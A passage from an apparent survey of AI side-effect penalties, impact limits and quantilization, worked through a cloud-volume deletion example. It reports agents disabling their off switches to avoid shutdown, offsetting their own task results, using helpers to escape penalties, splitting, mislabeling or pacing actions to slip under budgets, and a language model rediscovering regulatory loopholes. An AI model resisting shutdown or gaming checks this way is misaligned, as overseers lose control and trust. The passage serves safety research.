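This assumes that the penalty applies once, when the vase breaks. The detour is then the better route for any weight above 4.4. Suppose instead that the task is to reach the middle square of the top row, so the agent has to break the vase. That takes one move and scores 9 before the penalty, so the agent still breaks the vase if the weight is below 19.8. Any weight between 4.4 and 19.8 therefore protects the vase when there is a way around it and allows the damage when the task requires it.

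Krakovna and colleagues give a larger, less encouraging example, a world of two vases with four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, a deviation of 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, a deviation of 3/4, so breaking the second vase adds only half as much to the deviation as breaking the first.

The same thing happens with the 2,000 volumes in the running example, if deletion is permanent and the state of the world is defined by which volumes exist. The first deletion puts half of all states out of reach, the second another quarter, and the third another eighth. After ten deletions the total deviation is 0.999, and the remaining 1,990 deletions together add less than 0.001. If the agent earns 1 point per deletion, it deletes everything when the weight is below 2,000 and nothing when the weight is above that, so no weight makes it stop partway.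 The measure is also the same whether or not the deleted volumes are among the 40 in use.

### Attainable utility preservation

A state can be within reach and still be worthless, so Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, each describing a goal that the agent is not actually pursuing. For each one, *Q* is the total reward the agent could collect in the future if it took a given action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these totals compared with doing nothing:

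penalty = sum over auxiliary goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

total reward = task reward − *λ* × penalty ÷ scale

The penalty is divided by a scale, usually the sum of the *Q* values for doing nothing, so that it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. This method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary goal for each state and penalizes only losses.

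The auxiliary goals can be random. In tests by Turner and colleagues, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. The six-square world shows why so few may be enough. Suppose a random function gives each of the 11 states its own value, and the agent can go to the best state and stay there. With probability 5/11, the vase is intact in the best state, so breaking it lowers the value the agent can attain. The chance that breaking the vase doesn't lower the attainable value under any of five random functions is (6/11)^5, or about 5%.

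In a company, the designer would probably choose meaningful goals, such as answering every customer request. Deleting a volume in use would then carry a larger penalty than deleting an empty one, but only if the agent could predict the difference. It cannot do that from the faulty inventory.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose someone would switch the agent off if it did nothing. By hiding or disabling the switch, the agent can achieve more than in the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with a baseline in which the agent never acted, agents disabled the off switch when penalized only for losses but not when penalized for any change. They also note that penalizing any change leaves the agent less scope to bring about improvements.

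### The future-tasks approach

In 2020 Krakovna and others proposed a reward for keeping future tasks possible, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Leaving out a scaling factor, the formula given by Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, comes to this when outcomes are certain:

extra reward = average over future tasks of *γ*^max(*N*, *N*ᵦ)

*N* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete a future task from the current state, and *N*ᵦ is the number it would need from the baseline. The agent gets credit for a task only to the extent that it could also have completed the task from the baseline. If a task is impossible in the baseline, *N*ᵦ is infinite and the term is 0 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by preserving things that would have disappeared if it had not acted.

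When outcomes are certain, the extra reward for future tasks is equivalent to a relative reachability penalty. The penalty equals the average of *γ*^*N*ᵦ minus the extra reward. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent cannot influence the first term, so minimizing the penalty is the same as maximizing the reward. The two methods differ when chance affects how many steps a task takes. As with AUP, someone still has to decide which future tasks to count.

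### What the early experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and measures in three small gridworlds. Their agent trained for 10,000 episodes in each, with 20 repetitions. A separate score, hidden from the agent, was 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the undesired behavior.

| World | Undesired behavior | Score without penalty | Penalties that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility, measured from the starting state |
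| Vase | Taking a vase off a belt to save it, then putting it back | 0.98 | Most versions of all three measures, compared with never acting |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays for good | 0 | Unreachability, with every baseline |

In the first two worlds, the agent already behaved well most of the time without a penalty, so the penalty itself caused the failures there. The penalties that worked raised the score from 0.8 to nearly 1 in the sushi world and from 0 to nearly 1 in the box world. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

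For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden score. They also gave the agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. The results therefore show what a penalty can achieve with the best of the eight weights. A designer who had the hidden score in real life could train the agent on it directly and would not need a penalty.

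Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which featured a crate, a vase on a belt, an off switch, a person in the agent's way and a pallet on its way to someone. By default the agent used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and a penalty weight *λ* of 0.67. It never finished its task when *λ* exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale it was divided by, which left a reward of 1 − *λ*.

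*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), a follow-up to the original AUP work, tested the method in more complex environments. It used SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. A careless agent can wreck patterns unrelated to its task. AUP agents with a single random auxiliary reward completed their tasks and avoided many of these side effects.

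Relative reachability is harder to scale because the exact measure compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. The 2,000 volumes alone have 2^2,000 possible states. The paper suggests using a sample of representative states instead.

### Interference and offsetting

Taking the sushi off the belt is an example of interference, in which the agent prevents changes that other people or natural processes would have made. It happens when the baseline is the starting state, because the agent is penalized for every change, including those it did not cause. If another team created new volumes during the deletion job, the agent would have a reason to remove them. The problem is solved by using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too.

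The inaction baseline leads to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefits of its own task. In the vase world, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken if the agent had never acted. After saving the vase, the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An agent that repairs a crashed service would similarly have a reason to crash it again. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

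Yet some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example from the 2020 paper, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Under a stepwise baseline that accounts for later effects, the agent is penalized for the vase's predicted breakage when it opens the door. Closing the door does not reduce that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. A cloud agent that opens a network port for a file transfer should likewise close it afterward.

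The 2020 paper proposes allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every moment in which the task remains done, so that undoing the task costs more than it saves. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects that come with the finished task.
- Many tasks, such as keeping a service running, have no moment at which they are done.
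- An agent that goes on earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown.

They suggest using a causal diagram to separate the consequences of the completed task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of steps along the way, which it may undo. This works only if someone has such a diagram and the task has a clear goal. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a short series of actions and compares the whole series with doing nothing. The agent could then close the door without reversing changes from long ago that other people may have come to rely on.

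### Delayed effects and unsafe inaction

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would not save it, so the agent never incurs a penalty.

Turner and colleagues calculate how large the error can be for an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at once should carry a penalty of 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*), or 250 at their usual setting of *γ* = 0.996. The simple formula gives a penalty of 1, because it assumes that an agent that waits one step could still disable the switch on the next. In the experiments, the version of AUP without a model of the future disabled the switch.

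The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single time, nine steps in. Krakovna and colleagues average the comparison over all later times, giving less weight to distant ones. Both methods need a simulator that models distant effects, such as the yearly use of the tax volume.

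Simulating an idle agent can make safe actions look dangerous, because some actions are safe only if the agent follows them up. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, which looks disastrous if the agent cannot prepare to land. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that stops steering on a winding road will crash, so a stepwise penalty does not count coffee the car spills if the crash would have spilled it anyway. Stopping can be similarly dangerous for an agent halfway through moving a database. A designer could define a safer default, such as following the road, but would need a separate one for each kind of task.

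### Size is not the same as harm

All of these measures estimate how much the agent changes, while people care about which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The agent would choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic process. Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme example from Armstrong. If a system's actions slightly unbalanced the Earth, the planets' orbits would shift over a billion years. That shift would displace so much mass that killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by the same measure.

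A designer can build values into AUP by choosing the auxiliary goals, but this brings back the original problem of listing everything that matters. Naiff and Goel argue that making such a list is still easier than fully specifying human values, because people who disagree about whether an event is good often agree that it is important. The designer can also be cautious and count an action as high-impact if anyone would consider it so.

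Choosing the penalty's weight is also risky. The natural method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be very narrow or may not exist. A million small reductions might leave the agent idle, and the next might skip the safe range entirely. Later researchers have tried adjusting the weight while the agent works.

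### The helper problem

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can do. If the agent builds a helper that it does not control, neither measure counts the helper's abilities. In Armstrong's analysis, which Naiff and Goel summarize, a penalty for losing abilities still works because damage done by the helper also reduces what the first agent can do. But a penalty for gaining abilities can fail because the power goes to the helper. Persuading a person to act would have the same effect as building a helper.

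The penalty might discourage the agent from building the helper at all, but according to Naiff and Goel this restriction is loose. They add that a sufficiently powerful agent could get around relative reachability without a helper, since it could do great damage and still keep its own options open. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts avoids the helper problem because it describes the world rather than the agent, so it makes no difference who caused a change.

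Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a partial answer as part of a theory of corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or shut them down. The agent's objective has five terms, in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have a low impact.
5. Do the task.

The weights decrease by large enough steps that success at the task cannot make up for a failure on the safety terms. The fourth term is a version of AUP for an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world:

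low-impact term = −(average over auxiliary goals *i* of |expected *u*ᵢ now − expected *u*ᵢ after the action|)

Here *u*ᵢ is how well the world serves goal *i*, and the agent estimates it from its observations. Any helper the agent creates must have the same five terms, which closes the loophole for helpers created in the permitted way. But Nayebi proves that if an attacker can rewrite a helper's objective, no program can decide in every case whether the helper will ever misbehave. A check is feasible only over a limited number of steps.

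These results are theorems that depend on strong assumptions. The single-round version assumes that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, which rules out the moving belts that cause interference. The ideal agent also asks for approval before every action. In the running example, a person would have to review all 2,000 deletions, and a reviewer using the same faulty inventory would approve the 40 wrong ones.

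### How far penalties have reached language-model agents

Nayebi suggests calculating the low-impact term from a language model's internal representations, but leaves agents that use tools for hours to future work. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have tried a penalty modeled on AUP on working agents. They replace the *Q* values, which nobody can calculate for a realistic task, with ratings from weaker language models:

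penalty = sum over raters *i* of |rating *i* of the action − rating *i* of a safe default|

The penalty affects which action the system selects and involves no training. In one text adventure game, five raters judged harm, honesty and similar matters. With a target of 10%, the penalty reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average game reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The safe default was the available action with the fewest violations, so the method needed a way to identify violations in advance.

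Another approach is to label what each tool does instead of measuring its impact. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort tools into four kinds: those that only calculate, those that read, those that make correctable changes, and those that do something irreversible. The last kind includes sending an email, since nobody can make the recipient forget it. A program can use these labels to check whether an agent asked before each irreversible action, read the current state before changing it, and avoided repeating actions such as payments.

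The researchers used this program to produce correct examples of office tasks and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate them. They then tested the model on harder office tasks and on an online shop whose tools were new to it.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 52% | 82% |
| Safety violations per office task | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Shopping tasks completed | 74% | 83% |
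| Irreversible shopping actions without confirmation, in 547 tasks | 7 | 24 |

Training almost eliminated violations with the office tools but made the model less careful in the shop. The tool descriptions the model saw did not include the labels, so it apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Adding the labels to the descriptions and varying the tool names during training reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

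Kovalenko and Redchych also trained some versions to avoid specific bad actions, which is closer to a penalty. The most careful version was trained to prefer a good action to a bad one in the same situation. It took only 5 irreversible shopping actions without confirmation, but it completed 67% of the shopping tasks, compared with 84% for a version given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone.

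## How penalties and hard limits differ

A side-effect penalty subtracts a set amount from an agent's reward for each unit of impact, so the agent can still have a large impact if the task's reward outweighs the penalty. An impact limit caps the total impact, however much reward the agent must give up to stay within it. The penalty works like a tax on pollution, and the limit like a cap on it.

Suppose each deletion in the running example saves the company between $0 and $200 in storage rent, with the savings spread evenly across the 2,000 volumes. As before, each deletion has an expected loss of $100. If the company subtracts $100 from the agent's reward per deletion, the agent deletes the 1,000 volumes whose deletion saves more than $100. A limit of 1,000 deletions has the same effect if the agent deletes the most expensive volumes first. Now suppose the provider doubles its rents, so that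 savings range from $0 to $400.

| After rents double | Penalty of $100 per deletion | Limit of 1,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes deleted | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Saving from the next volume on the list | $100 | $200 |

The limit forces the agent to leave alone a volume that would save $200, so it now works like a $200 penalty.

If $100 is the right price, the penalty does better, because the 500 extra deletions save $75,000 and add only $50,000 in expected losses. The limit does better if the company cannot afford to lose more than $100,000. The limit also helps when the price is wrong. If 20% of the volumes were in use, the expected loss would be $1.5 million under the penalty and $1 million under the limit. If rents rose again, only the expected loss under the penalty would grow.

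### The link through constrained optimization

A limit gives the agent a constrained optimization problem, which is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping impact at or below a set level. A standard method replaces the constraint with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximizes this:

task reward − *λ* × (impact − limit)

For a given *λ*, the term *λ* × limit is constant, so it does not affect the agent's choice. Dropping it leaves the general formula for a side-effect penalty. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe the penalty weight as the multiplier on an implied set of constraints. In the rent example, the multiplier for a limit of 1,000 deletions is $100 at the old rents and $200 at the new ones.

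In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that some penalty weight gives the same solution as a hard limit when the problem is convex, which roughly means that each further unit of impact brings a smaller gain. Finding that weight can take repeated training runs, because it does not directly set the acceptable amount of impact. In one example, where a neural network must use only half of its parameters, searching for a suitable weight takes seven training runs, while a method that adjusts the weight during training takes one. They add that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest.

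Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. A limit applied during training therefore gives less assurance than a counter that blocks further actions once the limit is reached.

### When no penalty weight matches the limit

In non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that gives the same result as the limit. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos *x* for angles between 0° and 90° while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. With a penalty instead, the designer minimizes cos *x* + *c* × sin *x*, and no weight *c* gives 30°. Any weight below 1 gives 90°, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0°, which is more cautious than necessary.

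Relative reachability has the same problem with the 2,000 volumes. As calculated earlier, each further deletion adds less to the penalty, so the agent deletes either all of them or none. A hard limit of 0.9 on the same measure would stop the agent after three deletions.

When an agent can only take an action or not take it, no penalty weight produces a result in between. Suppose an action earns 10 points and has a deviation of 0.5, and the penalty is the deviation multiplied by the weight. The agent takes the action at any weight below 20. If the reward rises to 1,000 points, it takes the action at any weight below 2,000. A hard limit of 0.4 on deviation blocks the action regardless of the reward.

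But a limit helps only if it measures the right thing. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities move from the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the original model takes a certain worthless action once in a trillion times, and the reward function mistakenly gives it a billion points. Taking it once in a million times raises the average reward by 1,000 but raises the KL divergence by only about 0.00001. A penalty on the divergence would barely discourage this change, and a hard cap would allow it. According to the paper, true quality would then probably barely improve. It recommends bounding the reward or making sure its errors are not heavy-tailed.

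In reinforcement learning, penalties and hard limits are closely related but not equivalent. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best reward under the limits equals the value of the penalized problem with the best penalty weights, as long as some policy (a rule for choosing actions) meets the limits with room to spare. However, an agent trained with those weights may still behave wrongly.

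*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The agent can achieve this by choosing at random between the available moves. But if each place has a fixed reward, the agent neglects the region with the lower reward. If the two regions have equal rewards, policies that neglect one of them score at least as well as the right policy.

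Their solution is to keep changing the weights while the agent works, because no single setting produces the right behavior. The reward for a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent's behavior then meets the limits in the long run.

### The volume deletions under both

A side-effect penalty protects the volumes in use only if its auxiliary goals depend on them and the agent can identify them. Suppose the agent can identify 30 of the 40 volumes in use from traffic logs, and the penalty is large enough to make it skip those 30. A limit of 250 deletions caps the total but does not distinguish volumes in use from the rest.

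| Arrangement | Volumes deleted | Expected wrong deletions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000 | 40 | $200,000 |
| Penalty | 1,970 | 10 | $50,000 |
| Limit | 250 | 5 | $25,000 |
| Both | 250 | 1.3 | about $6,300 |

The penalty and the limit each cover a weakness of the other. If the logs are missing and the agent sees no traffic, the expected loss returns to $200,000 with the penalty alone but is only $25,000 with both. If all 40 volumes in use are at the top of the list, the company loses $200,000 with the limit alone but only $50,000 with both.

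The penalty also gives the agent a reason to choose the less harmful of two actions even when both would fit within the limit.

### What each one needs and whom it binds

| | Side-effect penalty | Impact limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A model that predicts what an action will change | A meter that records what the agent has done |
| When it acts | While the agent trains or plans | When the agent tries to carry out an action |
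| Whom it binds | The agent whose objective includes it | Everyone whose actions pass through the meter |
| Delayed effects | Count if the model predicts them | Do not matter to a cap on actions, which counts each one at once |

Loss budgets and penalties both need estimates. A loss budget can deduct the same amount for every action of a given type, while a penalty requires comparing each action with its baseline.

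A penalty used only in training leaves nothing in place to stop the agent afterward. If the operator replaces the model, or the agent delegates work to another agent, the new model or the other agent may never have had that training. Penalties on separate agents, like separate caps, also don't limit the agents' combined impact.

A fixed limit gives some protection to the volume that the company reads at tax time, even though nobody would notice its loss for months. If the agent deletes 250 volumes at random, there is a one in eight chance that this volume is among them.

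### Tuning the penalty from observed losses

An operator can combine the two by choosing an acceptable rate of harm and letting a program adjust the penalty weight to meet it. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, provide the rule, and Overman and Bayati apply it to the penalty weight in their AUP-style system. After each action, the program makes this update:

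new *λ* = *λ* + *η* × (loss − target)

The loss is a number from 0 to 1, the target is the average loss the operator accepts, and *η* (eta) sets how fast the weight changes. With a target of 10% and *η* = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. The weight stays level if the agent causes one such loss for every nine harmless actions.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After *T* actions:

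final *λ* = starting *λ* + *η* × (total loss − *T* × target)

average loss = target + (final *λ* − starting *λ*) ÷ (*η* × *T*)

The weight cannot climb forever. Above some value, *λ*ₛ, the agent always chooses its safe default, which by assumption causes no loss, so the next update lowers the weight. If the weight starts no higher than *λ*ₛ + *η*, it never exceeds that value, and therefore:

average loss ≤ target + ((*λ*ₛ − starting *λ*) ÷ *η* + 1) ÷ *T*

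The last term shrinks toward zero as the agent keeps acting. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but it requires a safe default and a reliable measurement of each loss.

Overman and Bayati used two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. One was *Hero of Kendrickstone*, described earlier. They ran each setting ten times for 100 steps. Their loss counts only the violations that the least harmful available choice would have avoided.

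| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The rates came close to their targets, although they were slightly too high for the 5% target, probably because 100 steps are too few. At these settings, the average loss is still one percentage point above the target if the weight ends 0.1 above its starting value. A 15% target did not reduce the reward in the first game, but it reduced the reward by about a fifth in the second.

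They also compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where an agent crosses cells that contain many animals in summer and few in winter. Both versions harmed animals in about 23% of steps, but the adjustable version earned more reward (70 against 62), and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

In a shorter test of 70 steps per season, the adjustable version did less harm in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because the agent also explored more. But the result shows that the rule moves losses toward the target rather than minimizing harm, because the program lowers the penalty whenever losses are below the target.

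The same rule can adjust a limit. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest letting an agent choose the most useful action whose predicted loss is under a cap. The cap would fall after losses and rise after harmless actions.

### Why an average does not cover one irreversible loss

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated robot crossing a square full of pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. With the smallest step size, the average was 3.3 meters, but the robot collided with someone. Larger steps prevented collisions, but the robot still came within 1.1 to 1.3 meters of a pedestrian.

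Like an error budget, an average lets many harmless actions offset a disaster. If losing a $5 million database counts as a loss of 1, a target average loss of 0.1% over 2,000 deletions allows two such losses. A $5,000 error counts as only 0.001 on this scale, so it barely changes the weight.

The program also raises the weight only after a loss. Overman and Bayati describe a case in which an agent prefers a harmful action to the safe default by a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.9, the weight starts at 0, the target is 10% and *η* is 0.1, the agent takes the harmful action ten times before the weight is high enough to deter it. If the action is irreversible, even one time may be too many. Starting with a high weight only postpones the problem, because each harmless action lowers the weight until it no longer deters the harmful one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well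 suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for them.

Late complaints weaken the guarantee further. If the program learns of each loss within *D* actions, the bound on the average loss over *T* actions rises by *D* ÷ *T*. At 50 deletions a minute and a detection delay of 20 minutes, *D* is 1,000, so the bound over the 2,000 deletions rises by 50 percentage points, which makes it useless. If the agent spreads the same work evenly over a month, *D* is about 1 and the bound rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

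### Quantilization

Another method limits how far an agent may depart from behavior that people trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. The agent, called a quantilizer, ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the human, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

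The bound on cost takes two steps. Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1 ÷ *q* times as likely as before, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves in detail. If *p*(*a*) is the trusted probability of action *a* and *c*(*a*) is its hidden cost, which is never negative, then:

expected cost = sum over actions of (quantilizer's probability of *a*) × *c*(*a*)

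≤ sum over actions of (*p*(*a*) ÷ *q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1 ÷ *q*) × trusted expected cost

Suppose the company has 1,000 cleanup plans that its engineers were equally likely to write. One of them would destroy a $5 million database, so a plan chosen at random has an expected cost of $5,000. That plan also frees the most storage, so it ranks first.

| Method | Chance of the destructive plan | Expected cost |
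|---|---|---|
| Imitation (*q* = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | $50,000 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | $500,000 |
| Maximizer | Certain | $5 million |

The designer does not need to know which plan is destructive or why. An agent that subtracts a penalty for unusual behavior and then picks the single best plan lacks this protection. All 1,000 plans are equally usual, so they incur the same penalty and the destructive one still ranks first. *When to use quantilization* makes the general point that such agents tend to settle on one action and that nothing limits that action's hidden loss.

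Quantilization can be described as either a limit or a penalty. As a limit, it caps how much more likely an action may become than it is under a trusted distribution. According to *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, an agent also becomes a quantilizer if its designer penalizes the largest ratio between the agent's action probabilities and the trusted ones. Penalizing KL divergence, which averages over actions, does not cap each action in this way.

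Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot earned rewards for leaning forward, and an ordinary reward-maximizing agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat such agents in all three games. They also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

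The bound also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. If another of the 1,000 plans had a hidden benefit of $5 million, the trusted average cost would be zero, but a quantilizer might exclude the beneficial plan and keep the destructive one. Applying the method repeatedly also weakens the bound. If harm requires three particular deletions in a row and the method makes each ten times as likely, the combination becomes 1,000 times as likely. The company should therefore apply the method once to a whole plan rather than to each deletion.

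*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that lowering *q* may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. One candidate is a learned model of human behavior. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that using a KL constraint to keep an advanced agent close to a model that predicts a trusted policy does not reliably control the agent. They study KL constraints rather than quantilizers, but a quantilizer built on a learned model would also depend on how much probability the model gives to actions the human would never take.

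In the running example, the engineers use the same faulty inventory as the agent. If every plan they might write deletes all 40 volumes in use, the trusted cost is $200,000, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 guarantees only an expected loss of at most $2 million.

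## How thresholds are evaded and what prevents it

An agent can stay under every threshold and still do more damage than its operator meant to allow. The simplest way is to split one large action into several that each stay under a threshold. Splitting may be accidental, for example when a tool accepts only 100 items at a time. An attacker may also split actions to avoid a check, and an agent trained on results may learn to do it because it earns more reward. Adding a missing check stops the accidental case, but an attacker or a trained agent may find another gap.

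### Accidents

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks company policy. The examples are constructed, so they show how such failures can happen but not how often.

In one example, an insurer wants a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in losses over the past five years. An agent reads a file that lists $210,000 in losses, compares the figure with the limit, and sends the customer for an automatic quote. A second document arrives with another $75,000 claim. The total is now $285,000, but no program repeats the check, and the insurer issues the quote without a review.

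In another case, a purchasing agent needs approval for any purchase over $100, and company policy limits its spending to $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases, none of which needs approval, and the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Kurady and colleagues distinguish such cases from bugs because every component does what its designers specified. This one looks more like an ordinary omission, since the company has a daily limit but no program that adds up the day's spending. The omission is easy to make, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) warns of the same gap for agents that issue refunds or change credit limits, where a ceiling on each action leaves the total unlimited.

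In a third example, the count shrinks before anyone checks it. The insurer requires a senior person to review any application with three or more irregularities, and this application has four. One program corrects an address, another merges a duplicate claim, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The final check finds only one irregularity, so the application goes through. Each program had permission to make its change, and no single change would have avoided the review. The same could happen to a cap on deletions if several programs each leave out some volumes, such as test disks or presumed duplicates, before another program counts the batch.

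Errors in the accounting software can also defeat a limit. *Concordat* (2026) presents software that deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent an allowance of −$100 would have raised the parent's allowance by $100. It also let agents continue after they had used up a dollar budget. The developers fixed both errors in the next version.

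### Attackers and operators with something to gain

An attacker who controls an agent can try to make a large loss look small in the accounts:

| Method | What the account records |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Many small actions instead of a large one |
| Spreading | A small total in each of several accounts |
| Mislabeling | A cheap type of action instead of an expensive one |
| Pacing | A small total in each period |

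In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget limited the splitting of large actions into smaller ones, but mislabeled actions and actions spread out over time still caused problems. Mohammadi adds that an attacker can do harm without exceeding the budget, by reserving so much of it that too little is left for anyone else's work.

The operator may also want the recorded risk to be low. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers a company that insures its agents and pays a charge for each risky action. Besides splitting and spreading its actions, the company could declare a reliable model to the insurer and then run a cheaper, less reliable one. A penalty deters this only if it is large enough to make up for the cases that nobody detects:

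smallest sufficient penalty = gain from misreporting ÷ chance of detection

If misreporting saves the company $10,000 and the insurer has a 5% chance of detecting it, the penalty must be at least $200,000 to deter it. No penalty is large enough to deter misreporting that the insurer has no chance of detecting.

### Agents trained on results

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model learns to exploit rules when training rewards it for results. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these on real regulations, on subjects such as drug patents and bankruptcy, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They invented the other 40 and planted loopholes in them.

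The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the outcome of each plan and scored it, and training rewarded high-scoring plans that broke none of the stated rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the software added a rule against it before the next round.

In the historical systems, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. Training accounts for only part of this result, since the same model without the extra training found 53.75% of the loopholes when it wrote an equal number of plans. In the systems set in fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one (60.6% against 52.1%). The model may also have read about the historical loopholes before the experiment, since they are public.

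Larger penalties did little to stop the model from finding loopholes. The scoring systems deduct points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the original penalty the model rediscovered most of the loopholes, probably because a successful loophole avoids the penalized outcomes, whatever the size of the penalty.

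New rules were also of limited use. In five systems run for 100 rounds, the number of loopholes kept growing. Later plans often used the same basic method as earlier ones but complied with the wording of the new rules.

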